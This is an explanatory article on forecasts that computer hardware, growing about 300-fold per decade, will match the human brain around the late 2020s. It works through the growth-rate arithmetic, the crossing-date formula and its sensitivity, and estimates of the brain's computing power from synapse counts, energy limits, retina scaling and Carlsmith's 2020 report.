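# Can computing hardware keep growing 300-fold per decade, and when does it match the brain?

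## What the claim says and how growth is measured

Some engineers have tried to calculate when computers will match the human brain. They estimate how much hardware the brain amounts to, then project the past growth of computer hardware forward until it reaches that estimate. A common version of the claim is that the complexity of computers multiplies by about 300 every decade and, at that rate, will equal the complexity of the human brain in a specific year, usually in the late 2020s.

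The claim combines a growth rate, a brain figure (the amount of memory or computing speed that an author takes to equal the human brain) and a crossing date (the year when hardware reaches the brain figure). The crossing date follows by arithmetic from the growth rate, the brain figure and the size of the machine at the start, so any error in those carries over into the date. A machine that reaches the brain figure has hardware parity with the brain, a term that covers only the amount of hardware, not what the machine could do with it.

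The 300-fold figure is rounded from 316, the growth per decade implied by two sources. Giorgio Buttazzo's *Artificial Consciousness* (2001) says the memory of personal computers grew tenfold every four years. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall wrote in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, in a passage he later posted on the Foresight Institute's website, that computers gain 2.5 powers of ten per decade at the same price. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, from the AI research group AI Impacts, also gives a rate of tenfold in four years but calls it a "fairly wild guess".

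The three sources apply the growth rate to different quantities. Buttazzo applies it to the memory in a typical PC, Hall to the speed that a given amount of money buys, and AI Impacts to the amount of communication between a machine's parts that a given amount of money buys. It is slightly suspicious that three different quantities would grow at the same rate.

### Complexity as a count

"Complexity" in these forecasts means an amount of hardware. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, used the word this way in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965) to describe the growth of integrated circuits, now known as chips. He measured a chip's complexity by the number of components on it. He explained in his *1995 SPIE Speech* that a component is a transistor, resistor, diode or capacitor.

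Moore's original measure of complexity was the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component, not on the most crowded chip anyone could make. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, until so many chips come out faulty that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at 50 components per chip. *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975) instead plotted the component counts of complex circuits by year of introduction, which is closer to a record of what manufacturers could make than of what was cheapest.

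Buttazzo applied the word to the brain, arguing that a conscious machine would need a neural network "at least as complex as the human brain". He measured that complexity by the memory needed to store one number for every synapse, the connection between two nerve cells. Counting bits of memory is close to counting components, because a computer's main working memory keeps each bit in its own capacitor. Hall's measure, operations per second, is further from a component count because it also depends on how fast the components switch.

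Hardware complexity here means the number of components in a machine, or its memory capacity or speed. It is unrelated to computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and storage needed to solve them. It also doesn't depend on how the parts fit together, so a chip with twice as many identical memory cells is twice as complex in Moore's sense, even if its design is no more intricate.

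### Doubling times and decade factors

People quote exponential growth as a percentage per year, as a doubling time or as a factor per decade. These are the same information in different dress. If a quantity doubles every T months, then a decade of 120 months contains 120/T doublings, and

decade factor = 2^(120/T).

The doubling time in months is about 36 divided by the number of powers of ten gained per decade. Hall's 2.5 powers of ten give a doubling about every 14.4 months, and the rounded factor of 300 gives 14.6 months.

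| Doubling time | Growth per year | Factor per decade | Powers of ten per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 100% | 1,024 | 3.0 |
| 14.6 months | 77% | about 300 | 2.5 |
| 18 months | 59% | about 100 | 2.0 |
| 24 months | 41% | 32 | 1.5 |
| 36 months | 26% | about 10 | 1.0 |

Small differences in doubling time between neighbouring rows compound into large differences in growth. Over thirty years, a quantity that doubles every 14.6 months grows 27 million-fold, one that doubles every 18 months grows about a million-fold, and one that doubles every two years grows 33,000-fold.

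People have used "Moore's law" to mean nearly every rate in the upper part of the table. In 1965 Moore described components as doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. Buttazzo gives the law as a doubling every 18 months. Hall says that it "can be stated" as 2.5 powers of ten per decade. A forecaster who says only that computers follow Moore's law could therefore mean anything from 32-fold to 1,024-fold growth per decade.

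### Bytes, operations and orders of magnitude

Computer memory is measured in bytes. A byte is eight bits, each a 0 or 1, and can hold one letter of plain English text. A megabyte is a million bytes, roughly the text of a long novel, and a gigabyte is a thousand megabytes. On Buttazzo's fitted curve, a typical personal computer had 1 megabyte of working memory in 1990 and 100 megabytes in 1998. A laptop with 16 gigabytes has 16,000 times as much memory as the 1990 machine.

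The usual unit of speed is the FLOP/s, or floating-point operation per second. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP without the "per second" is a total number of operations. A machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a machine a tenth as fast performs the same number in ten days. Researchers measure training compute, the total number of operations used to produce an AI model, in FLOP. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Developers can increase training compute by running the same machine for longer, so this figure is not a growth rate for hardware.

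Because the numbers span such a wide range, it is easiest to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Hall rates each machine by its exponent, so a machine rated 11 performs 10¹¹ operations per second. Every row of the following table except the last comes from his figures. The last is LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that took first place in June 2026 on TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers.

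| Machine | Operations per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Person with pencil and paper | 0.01 | −2 |
| ENIAC, an electronic computer of 1945 | about 5,000 | 3.7 |
| Classic Macintosh | about 330,000 | 5.5 |
| Cray-1 supercomputer, about 1977 | 100 million | 8 |
| Top-end PC, 2007 | 100 billion | 11 |
| Roadrunner supercomputer, as planned in 2007 | 10¹⁵ | 15 |
| LineShine, 2026 | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 18.3 |

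On this scale, a 300-fold increase adds about 2.5 to a rating, wherever it starts. The rows are not strictly comparable, since some count instructions of any kind and LineShine's figure counts floating-point operations in a benchmark run. But a twofold error shifts a rating by only 0.3, so errors of that size have little effect on the table.

A larger discrepancy comes from the length of the numbers. TOP500 ranks machines on arithmetic with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulation needs, but much AI work can use 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process. LineShine runs 3.6 times as fast when it can use lower precision for some calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Machines with accelerators, chips built for many parallel calculations, gain more. Comparing an earlier 64-bit figure with a later 8-bit figure therefore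 overstates how much the hardware has improved.

### Four quantities that go by the name of computing

Even if everyone agrees on the units, "computing has grown 300-fold" can refer to how much computing fits on one chip, how much a fixed sum buys, how much the largest machine has, or how much the whole world buys and runs. These have each grown at a different rate.

Moore's law is about how much fits on one chip, counted in transistors or, for memory chips, in bits. That mostly reflects what manufacturers can do with a piece of silicon. It doesn't include how many chips a buyer can afford, and a computer may contain one processor or a hundred thousand.

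When Hall added "at the same price level", he meant price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys after inflation. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, measures it for AI chips by adding up the performance of all the chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what the buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. By that measure it has risen about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. This measure tracks the average purchase, so it can differ widely from one that tracks the best value available, even when both are correct. Late in 2025, the average dollar bought 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the length of the numbers), while the best-value chip counted, one of Google's own, offered 3.6 × 10¹² per dollar.

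The size of the largest machine depends on its owner's budget as much as on the chips. A builder with ten times the money can buy ten times as many of the same chips, though making them work together is a separate problem. There is also some doubt about which machine is the largest. TOP500 has ranked supercomputers since 1993, and its top ten did not change between June and November 2026. The combined speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4% over those months, according to Tom's Hardware. By contrast, Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips to 760,000 by late May 2026.

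Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. The peak comes from the specification sheet, and real programs often fall short of it. A TOP500 score is the speed of an actual run on 64-bit numbers, so the two measures can't go on one chart without a good deal of adjustment.

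That seven-month doubling also shows the limits of the conversion formula. The formula correctly converts it to a factor of about 145,000 per decade, but the observations cover less than two years, and nobody has seen growth continue at that rate for a decade.

Growth can also be measured by the world's total computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an early count of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, whose chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts of power. By November 2026 the largest known AI data centers by themselves held 15.8 million, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). These counts understate the world total because they cover only the main makes of AI chip and leave out the phones, laptops and ordinary servers that do most of the world's everyday computing.

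The growth rate of the world total also depends on whether one counts new chips or all the chips in existence. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It estimates that the stock of all such chips tripled during 2025. The two rates can differ in any given year because sales add to the stock and retirements reduce it.

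The four quantities are connected, which helps to separate the effect of better technology from that of bigger budgets. The computing power sold in a year equals the money spent multiplied by the computing power each dollar buys. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.49-fold, spending must grow about 1.7-fold. This estimate is rough, because the two series start a year apart and weight the chips slightly differently, but it suggests that more than half of the recent growth in new AI computing, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending.

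Growth of 300-fold per decade means 77% a year. Some of the recent rates above are well over that and others are under it, so whether the claim holds depends on which quantity its author meant. The choice also affects the date when hardware matches the brain. Buttazzo conceded that personal computers were not the best machines available, but thought that other numbers would bring the date forward by "only a few years". In Hall's ratings for 2007, the supercomputer that IBM was about to build is four powers of ten above a top-end PC. At 300-fold per decade, or about 2.5 powers of ten, closing that gap would take sixteen years.

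## How a growth rate is turned into a date

Buttazzo got his date by working out how much memory a computer would need to hold a network the size of the brain, then finding the year in which a typical PC would have that much. He assumed the brain has 10¹² neurons with about 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁵ synapses in total. Each synapse is stored as a 4-byte number, so the synapses need 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 4 million gigabytes. He raised this to 5 million to leave room for each neuron's output and other internal states.

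He then plotted the memory of typical PCs since 1980, found that it grew tenfold every four years, and fitted a formula to it:

year = 1966 + 4 log₁₀(bytes).

The logarithm counts powers of ten. A megabyte is 10⁶ bytes, so its logarithm is 6 and the formula gives 1966 + 24 = 1990. The brain figure of 5 × 10¹⁵ bytes has a logarithm of about 15.7, which gives 2028.8, and Buttazzo rounded this to 2029. Leaving out the extra million gigabytes changes the answer only slightly, to 2028.4.

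The 4 in the formula is the number of years that memory takes to grow tenfold. A decade contains two and a half such periods, so memory grows by a factor of 10^2.5, or about 316, per decade. The 1966 is the year in which the fitted line reaches a single byte when extended back to before PCs were sold.

Buttazzo published the calculation again in 2008, with the same formula, the same examples from 1990 and 1998, and the same statement that memory had grown tenfold every four years during the last 20 years. By 2008 the formula implied that a typical PC had about 32 gigabytes of memory. The paper does not check this figure against the PCs released in the seven years since the first version.

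### Hall's version

In the passage on the Foresight Institute's website, Hall did the same calculation for speed instead of memory. He assumed the brain has up to 10¹¹ neurons, each with up to 10⁴ connections and firing up to 10² times per second. Multiplying these gives 10¹⁷ operations per second, or 17 on his scale. He lowered this to 16 because all three numbers were upper limits and the brain doesn't always run at full speed.

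A top-end PC in 2007 rated 11 on a scale that counts powers of ten, five short of the brain. Growing 300-fold per decade adds about 2.5 powers of ten, so PCs would catch up in twenty years, in 2027. Hall wrote "late 2020s", and he meant cheap machines, since his growth rate is for a fixed price.

The reduction from 17 to 16 was a judgement call, and it moved the date from 2031 to 2027. Hall also listed lower brain figures. A rating of 13.5, taken from the roboticist Hans Moravec, gives 2017. A rating of 11 represents the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's view that existing computers were already fast enough. Hall's best guess was Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 machines of that power around 2020. He considered the late 2020s the conservative case.

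### Where AI Impacts got its rate

AI Impacts used the same growth rate as Buttazzo and Hall, but it hadn't measured that rate for the quantity it was forecasting, the price of communication inside computers. It measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a large network that a machine can follow each second. Supercomputer owners had only been running the TEPS test since 2010, so there was no long-term trend to extrapolate.

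AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* based its price trend for TEPS on the trend for FLOP/s. The top supercomputers achieved 1 to 2 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, and AI Impacts took this fairly steady ratio as a reason to expect both to get cheaper at the same pace. FLOP/s per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous quarter-century, so AI Impacts assumed that TEPS per dollar would do the same.

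The three growth rates match partly because two of them measure the same thing. AI Impacts and Hall both describe growth in price-performance. It is less surprising that the two remaining quantities, PC memory and price-performance, grew at the same rate, since both come from the same industry over overlapping decades.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) used hardware prices to turn the growth rate into a date. It estimated that hardware with the brain's capacity for communication cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour to run, and calculated when that would fall to $100 an hour, the cost of a well-paid person. The price had to fall by a factor of 47 to 1,700, or 1.7 to 3.2 powers of ten. At four years per power of ten, that would take 6.7 to 12.9 years, which puts the date between 2022 and 2028. AI Impacts said it was "fairly unsure" of the growth rate.

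### The general formula

All of these calculations have the same form. Suppose a machine has capacity C today and gains g powers of ten per year. After t years it has a capacity of C × 10^(gt). Setting this equal to the brain figure B and solving for t gives

years to wait = log₁₀(B / C) / g.

The logarithm is the number of powers of ten that hardware still has to gain. For Hall, it is 5 and g is 0.25, and dividing 5 by 0.25 gives his twenty years.

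A tenfold error in the estimate of either the brain's capacity or present hardware capacity moves the date by 1/g years, where g is the growth rate in powers of ten per year. A twofold error moves it by one doubling time.

| Growth per decade | Powers of ten per year | Shift from a 2-fold error | Shift from a 10-fold error | Shift from a 1,000-fold error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316-fold | 0.25 | 1.2 years | 4 years | 12 years |
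| 100-fold | 0.20 | 1.5 years | 5 years | 15 years |
| 32-fold | 0.15 | 2 years | 6.6 years | 20 years |

Much of the method's appeal is that a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the date by only a few years, provided that growth is fast and the growth rate is correct.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also noted, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), that a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power would add only three to five years to his forecast. This matches the formula, which gives 3.3 years if speed doubles every 12 months and 5 years if it doubles every 18.

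Bostrom's dates for when supercomputers match the brain span two decades. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which ran at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Assuming the brain performs 10¹⁴ operations per second, he got 2004 to 2008, depending on the doubling time. Assuming 10¹⁷, he got 2015 to 2024, a year or two later than the formula gives. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years or so, and all his dates for the higher brain estimate fall after that.

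### Errors in the growth rate

A wrong growth rate causes a larger error because it changes the length of the whole wait. Closing Hall's gap of five powers of ten takes 20 years at 316-fold growth per decade and 33 years at 32-fold. If the gap were only one power of ten, the slower rate would add less than three years. The growth rate therefore matters most in long-range forecasts, where it also has the most time to change.

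Buttazzo's 1998 figure for a PC, 100 megabytes, has to grow by 7.7 powers of ten to reach 5 million gigabytes. At 316-fold growth per decade, that takes 31 years and gives 2029, as before. At 100-fold it takes 38 years and gives 2036, and at 32-fold it takes 51 years and gives 2049.

The 100-fold case is a doubling every 18 months, which is how Buttazzo states Moore's law. If he had used that rate, his date would have been 2036. He used the faster growth he found in PC memory, and brought in Moore's law only when he discussed whether the trend could last.

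In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1992) calculated that computers would match the brain in 2012, but this date depends heavily on one assumption about the growth rate. He started from a specialised Ricoh computer that processed 128 million neural connections per second, and he estimated the brain's rate at 2 × 10¹⁶, which is 8.2 powers of ten higher. He argued that every 18 months Moore's law doubles both the number of computing elements and the speed of each, so the total quadruples. If the total only doubles every 18 months, the date becomes 2033.

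AI Impacts later revised its rate. Its *recent trend in the cost of computing* found that between 2011 and 2017 the cheapest hardware was improving at a rate that would take 10 to 16 years to reach tenfold, compared with four years on the earlier trend. It also redid its comparison of hardware with a $100-an-hour person, using 2017 prices. With its highest estimate for the brain and its least favourable price, hardware still had to become about 430 times cheaper, which would take 10 or 11 years at the old rate and 26 to 42 at the new one. With its lowest estimate and most favourable price, hardware already cost no more than the person, so the growth rate doesn't affect the result.

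### Buttazzo's caveats

Buttazzo's date is for when computers match the brain's complexity, which he considered necessary but not sufficient for a conscious machine. He thought it necessary because simpler brains don't seem to produce conscious thought. But a PC with 5 million gigabytes of memory might still do nothing of interest. Somebody would also have to work out the theory of neural networks and the biology of the mind, and he thought it impossible to estimate how long that would take.

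By his reasoning, 2029 is the earliest year a PC could be conscious, and he doesn't estimate when one would be. That date depends on his threshold for consciousness. Anyone who thinks monkeys are conscious would set a lower threshold and get an earlier date.

He also expected readers to object that he was extrapolating mindlessly. In 2001, chip companies expected Moore's law to last another 15 to 20 years, until sometime between 2016 and 2021. For the remaining years, he assumed a new technology would replace the silicon chip, because computing had grown exponentially through several earlier changes of technology. The forecast depends on growth in those last years. If memory had followed his formula until 2020 and then stopped growing, a typical PC would have 32,000 gigabytes, about 160 times less than the forecast requires. The 2008 version repeats the estimate that Moore's law will last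 another 15 to 20 years, although seven years had passed.

His remark that other numbers would bring the date forward by only a few years covered the choice of a PC, linking computers together, and using hard disks to extend working memory.

The formula gives a factor of about 18 for five years of growth at 316-fold per decade. His remark therefore holds for any correction smaller than that, but several reasonable corrections are much larger.

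The machine could be larger than Buttazzo's typical PC, or it could be many computers linked together. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, says that the greatest supercomputers of the time could have a trillion bytes of memory, 10,000 times as much as that PC. Bostrom mentions a project to recruit a hundred thousand volunteers' machines over the internet. The brain figure could also be lower. Moravec gave the brain 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, a fiftieth of Buttazzo's total, and AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* put the brain's storage at 10 to 100 terabytes (10¹³ to 10¹⁴ bytes).

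The following table makes one change at a time to Buttazzo's calculation and leaves everything else as he had it.

| Change | Date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2029 | |
| Brain figure of 10¹⁴ bytes | 2022 | 7 years earlier |
| Brain figure of 10¹³ bytes | 2018 | 11 years earlier |
| Largest supercomputer instead of a typical PC | 2013 | 16 years earlier |
| 100,000 typical PCs linked together | 2009 | 20 years earlier |
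| Memory growing 100-fold per decade | 2036 | 7 years later |
| Memory growing 32-fold per decade | 2049 | 20 years later |

The supercomputer row assumes that the memory of the largest machines grows as fast as that of PCs, and the row for linked PCs does not account for how slowly they would exchange data. Still, a shift of 16 or 20 years is much more than a few years. Buttazzo's remark also covers only changes that would make the date earlier, whereas slower growth makes it up to two decades later.

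Using hard disks also brings the date forward. AI Impacts put the price of disk storage in 2015 at about $30 per terabyte, so Buttazzo's full 5 million gigabytes would have cost about $150,000. That is too much for a home computer, but a university department could have afforded it fourteen years before 2029. However, a computer takes far longer to fetch data from a disk than from its working memory.

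### Why other forecasters got similar dates

Buttazzo pointed out that Kurzweil, Moravec, and the writers Gregory Paul and Earl Cox had all made similar predictions. Their agreement is not good evidence, because they were not measuring the same thing. Moravec's date, the 2020s, was for a $1,000 computer running at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He thought that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough within a decade, but that nobody would use a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do. His later date therefore depends on price, which Buttazzo's calculation does not consider.

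*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, projects that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2023, which is his date for the hardware. According to Hall, 2029 is the year in which Kurzweil expected truly human-level machines, so it is a forecast of ability and matches Buttazzo's year by coincidence.

A predicted date can also stay the same while the numbers behind it change. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain, which he then put at 10¹³ operations per second, by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised the brain figure tenfold and lowered the price of the machine tenfold. The new target required a hundred times more computing per dollar, which should have added eight years at a growth rate of 316-fold per decade. His new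 date was still about 2030, because his updated data showed computing getting cheaper faster than before. The unchanged date doesn't show whether his errors cancelled out or the later inputs were better.

AI Impacts ran the calculation for the full range of published brain figures. At the low end, Grace (2015) used Moravec's figure and found that a brain's worth of computing cost about $3 an hour. That was 1.5 powers of ten below $100, so she ran the formula backwards and estimated that the price had fallen to $100 an hour in about 2009. At the high end, AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* gave a price of a trillion dollars an hour. The two prices are 11.5 powers of ten apart, which amounts to 46 years if prices fall tenfold every four years. AI Impacts concluded that the date lay in a "half-century long haze".

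A forecast can also use many sets of inputs instead of one. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, did this for brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. This produces a spread of dates and some idea of how likely each one is.

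## How much computing the brain is worth

Nobody can measure a brain's speed directly in FLOP/s, because brains don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Any such figure is converted from something else, such as nerve signals or energy use. The calculated figures run from about 10¹² to 10²¹ operations per second. Hardware growing 316-fold per decade would take 36 years to cross that range.

Most estimates of the brain's computing power start from the same biology. A neuron receives signals from other neurons through its synapses. If enough signals arrive close together, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, along its output fibre (the axon) to its synapses with other neurons. A spike arriving at a synapse resembles one step in an artificial neural network, where the program multiplies an incoming signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to a running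 total.

### Counting synapses and spikes

The most common method multiplies the number of synapses by the number of signals each one carries per second and the number of operations each signal is worth. Hall, Kurzweil and Bostrom all used it. Bostrom counted five operations per signal because he took each signal to carry about 5 bits. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle used a lower firing rate than any of them in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). Joseph Carlsmith used a lower one still in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

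| Author | Synapses | Signals per second at each synapse | Operations per signal | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10¹⁵ | 100 | 1 | 10¹⁷ |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he gave as 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 1 | 10¹⁶ |
| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |

The synapse counts in these estimates are within a factor of ten of each other, but the firing rates differ by a factor of up to 2,000. The older rates look much too high. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives typical averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second for neurons recorded in the human cortex and hippocampus. Some cortical neurons may reach 10 to 20 or more during a task. Many of these recordings come from patients and may not fully represent healthy brains, but the rates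 are far below 100 spikes per second. At one spike per second, Hall's count gives 10¹⁵ and Bostrom's gives 2.5 × 10¹⁵.

Bostrom's 100 can also be read as an update rate, since he noted that it corresponds to simulating the brain in steps of 10 milliseconds. A program that updates every synapse at every step updates each one 100 times per second, whether or not a spike arrives. Steps of 1 millisecond would make the total ten times higher, but Bostrom thought his other inputs were already too generous to justify the increase. On this reading, much of the gap between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ comes from how the simulation is written rather than from how the brain works.

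### What the energy supply allows

Merkle also worked out how many signals the brain can afford. The brain uses about 25 watts, and he rounded the part available for computing down to 10. Many axons have an insulating sheath with gaps about a millimetre apart, and a spike jumps from gap to gap. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that behaves like a small capacitor, and the cell then has to recharge it. The energy in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the square of the voltage:

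½ × (9 × 10⁻¹³ farads) × (0.11 volts)² ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules.

Ten watts is 10 joules per second, so the brain can pay for at most 2 × 10¹⁵ of these one-millimetre jumps each second.

To turn jumps into synapse operations, Merkle needed the distance between synapses. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. A synapse delays a signal by about a millisecond, so the signal can pass at most 100 synapses in that time, and it probably travels about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, and one operation per jump. Merkle thought the resulting limit of 2 × 10¹⁵ was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

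If Merkle was right, Hall's unadjusted 10¹⁷ is fifty times what the brain's energy supply allows. But his spacing between synapses is doubtful, because he counted the synapses that a signal passes one after another, whereas an axon branches and delivers the same spike to thousands of synapses in parallel. At one synapse per millimetre, a neuron with 10,000 synapses would need ten metres of axon, which seems far too long. The energy per synapse is therefore probably lower than he assumed, which would make the limit higher.

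Carlsmith's energy argument starts from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, so an ideal computer doing such arithmetic on the brain's roughly 20 watts could do at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The limit falls to about 10²¹ for 8-bit arithmetic and to 10¹⁹ for the way current chips multiply. Matching the brain could in principle require more computing than these limits allow, because the brain may not do anything like a FLOP, and in theory a machine can compute while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thought this unlikely, partly because several of the experts he consulted were confident that the requirement is far lower.

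### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to estimate the computing needed to match one part of the brain, based on programs that already do the same job, and scale that up to the whole brain. The usual choice is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, compared the retina's edge and motion detectors with computer vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ instructions per second (1,000 MIPS). He took the whole brain to be 100,000 times larger, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

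Merkle got a similar answer with different numbers. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. He assumed that each fibre's output takes about 100 additions, repeated 100 times per second, so the retina performs 10¹⁰ additions per second, ten times Moravec's figure. But he scaled up by the number of nerve cells, which makes the brain only 100 to 10,000 times larger than the retina, so his estimate for the brain was 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second.

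Both steps of the method are shaky. Carlsmith found that the scaling factor could be anywhere from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina can anticipate movement, signal that something expected is missing, and adjust to different levels of light. Recent neural networks that predict its output more fully need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling up those figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith gave these numbers little weight because nobody has shown that the retina's job needs networks that large.

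Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. This is a weak test because nobody had measured that efficiency independently, and one hundredth would have sounded just as reasonable.

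Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes visual information. EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, uses about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People recognise about ten images per second, so matching that speed takes 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. He then guessed that fully human performance would take 100 times more, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that this kind of sorting uses 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task would occupy between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the brain. Dividing 10¹² FLOP/s by those fractions gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

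With other guesses, his answer ranges from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. He admitted that the guesses were "very made-up", and it is hard to estimate what share of the visual cortex works on a task that people rarely do in isolation.

### Counting communication

AI Impacts measured the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), reasoning that communication often slows down large computers and may limit the brain too. It counted each spike crossing a synapse as one traversed edge. Nobody had managed to measure how often synapses carry spikes, so it used the firing rate of neurons, 0.1 to 2 per second. Multiplying that by 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The best supercomputer on the TEPS test in 2015 reached 2.3 × 10¹³, so the brain was between roughly equal to it and about thirty times faster.

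Up to this point the calculation is the same as the synapse count, with modern firing rates and a different unit. The results diverge only in the conversion from TEPS to FLOP/s. Using the supercomputers' ratio of about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain. But there is no particular reason for the brain to have the same balance of arithmetic and communication as a supercomputer. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely estimated that the brain's communication was no better than that of a single V100, a graphics processor costing about $10,000, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. Carlsmith reported both results without vetting either.

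### Carlsmith's best guess

Carlsmith put most weight on what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computing needed to model the brain's working parts in enough detail to do the brain's tasks. In his summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he argued that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. So a model needs to reproduce each cell's signalling and can leave out the rest of its chemistry.

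In ordinary signalling between neurons, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses per second. One FLOP per arrival is enough for a simple model, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allowed another 100 to a million FLOP/s per neuron for determining whether it fires. A million is enough for a Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents through the cell's membrane, though he expected many neuroscientists to find that much detail unnecessary. With about 10¹¹ neurons, this part also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

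That leaves learning and the brain's other ways of carrying signals, such as cells that aren't neurons and chemicals that spread between cells. Carlsmith considered learning a significant source of uncertainty, but several models of it fit within the same range, and many of the processes involved are slow. The other mechanisms may be important to how the brain works without adding much to the computing needed to match it. Compared with spikes, each is slower, less precise about where it acts, less common, or less clearly relevant to performing tasks.

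He judged that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a machine needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He chose a figure well below the top of his range because he found the arguments for lower numbers stronger. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work, so a program may not need to model each one. The brain also evolved under limits on space and energy, and evolution could never redesign it from scratch. Finally, applying the same method to a computer, by modelling its components one by one, could badly overestimate how much computing it does.

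Carlsmith, whose academic background is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts. He warned that those who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

He also cautioned that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough, but that better software might need less. Suppose the only bridge across a river is made of steel, and you want to know how many bricks a brick one would take. Studying the steel bridge might convince you that 100,000 bricks are enough, but it wouldn't tell you the smallest number that would do, and it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge "equals". The estimate applies only if the machine has enough memory and can move data fast enough. It also covers only the computing needed to run a finished system, not to produce one. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture, but its developers used about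 10¹⁹ to train it.

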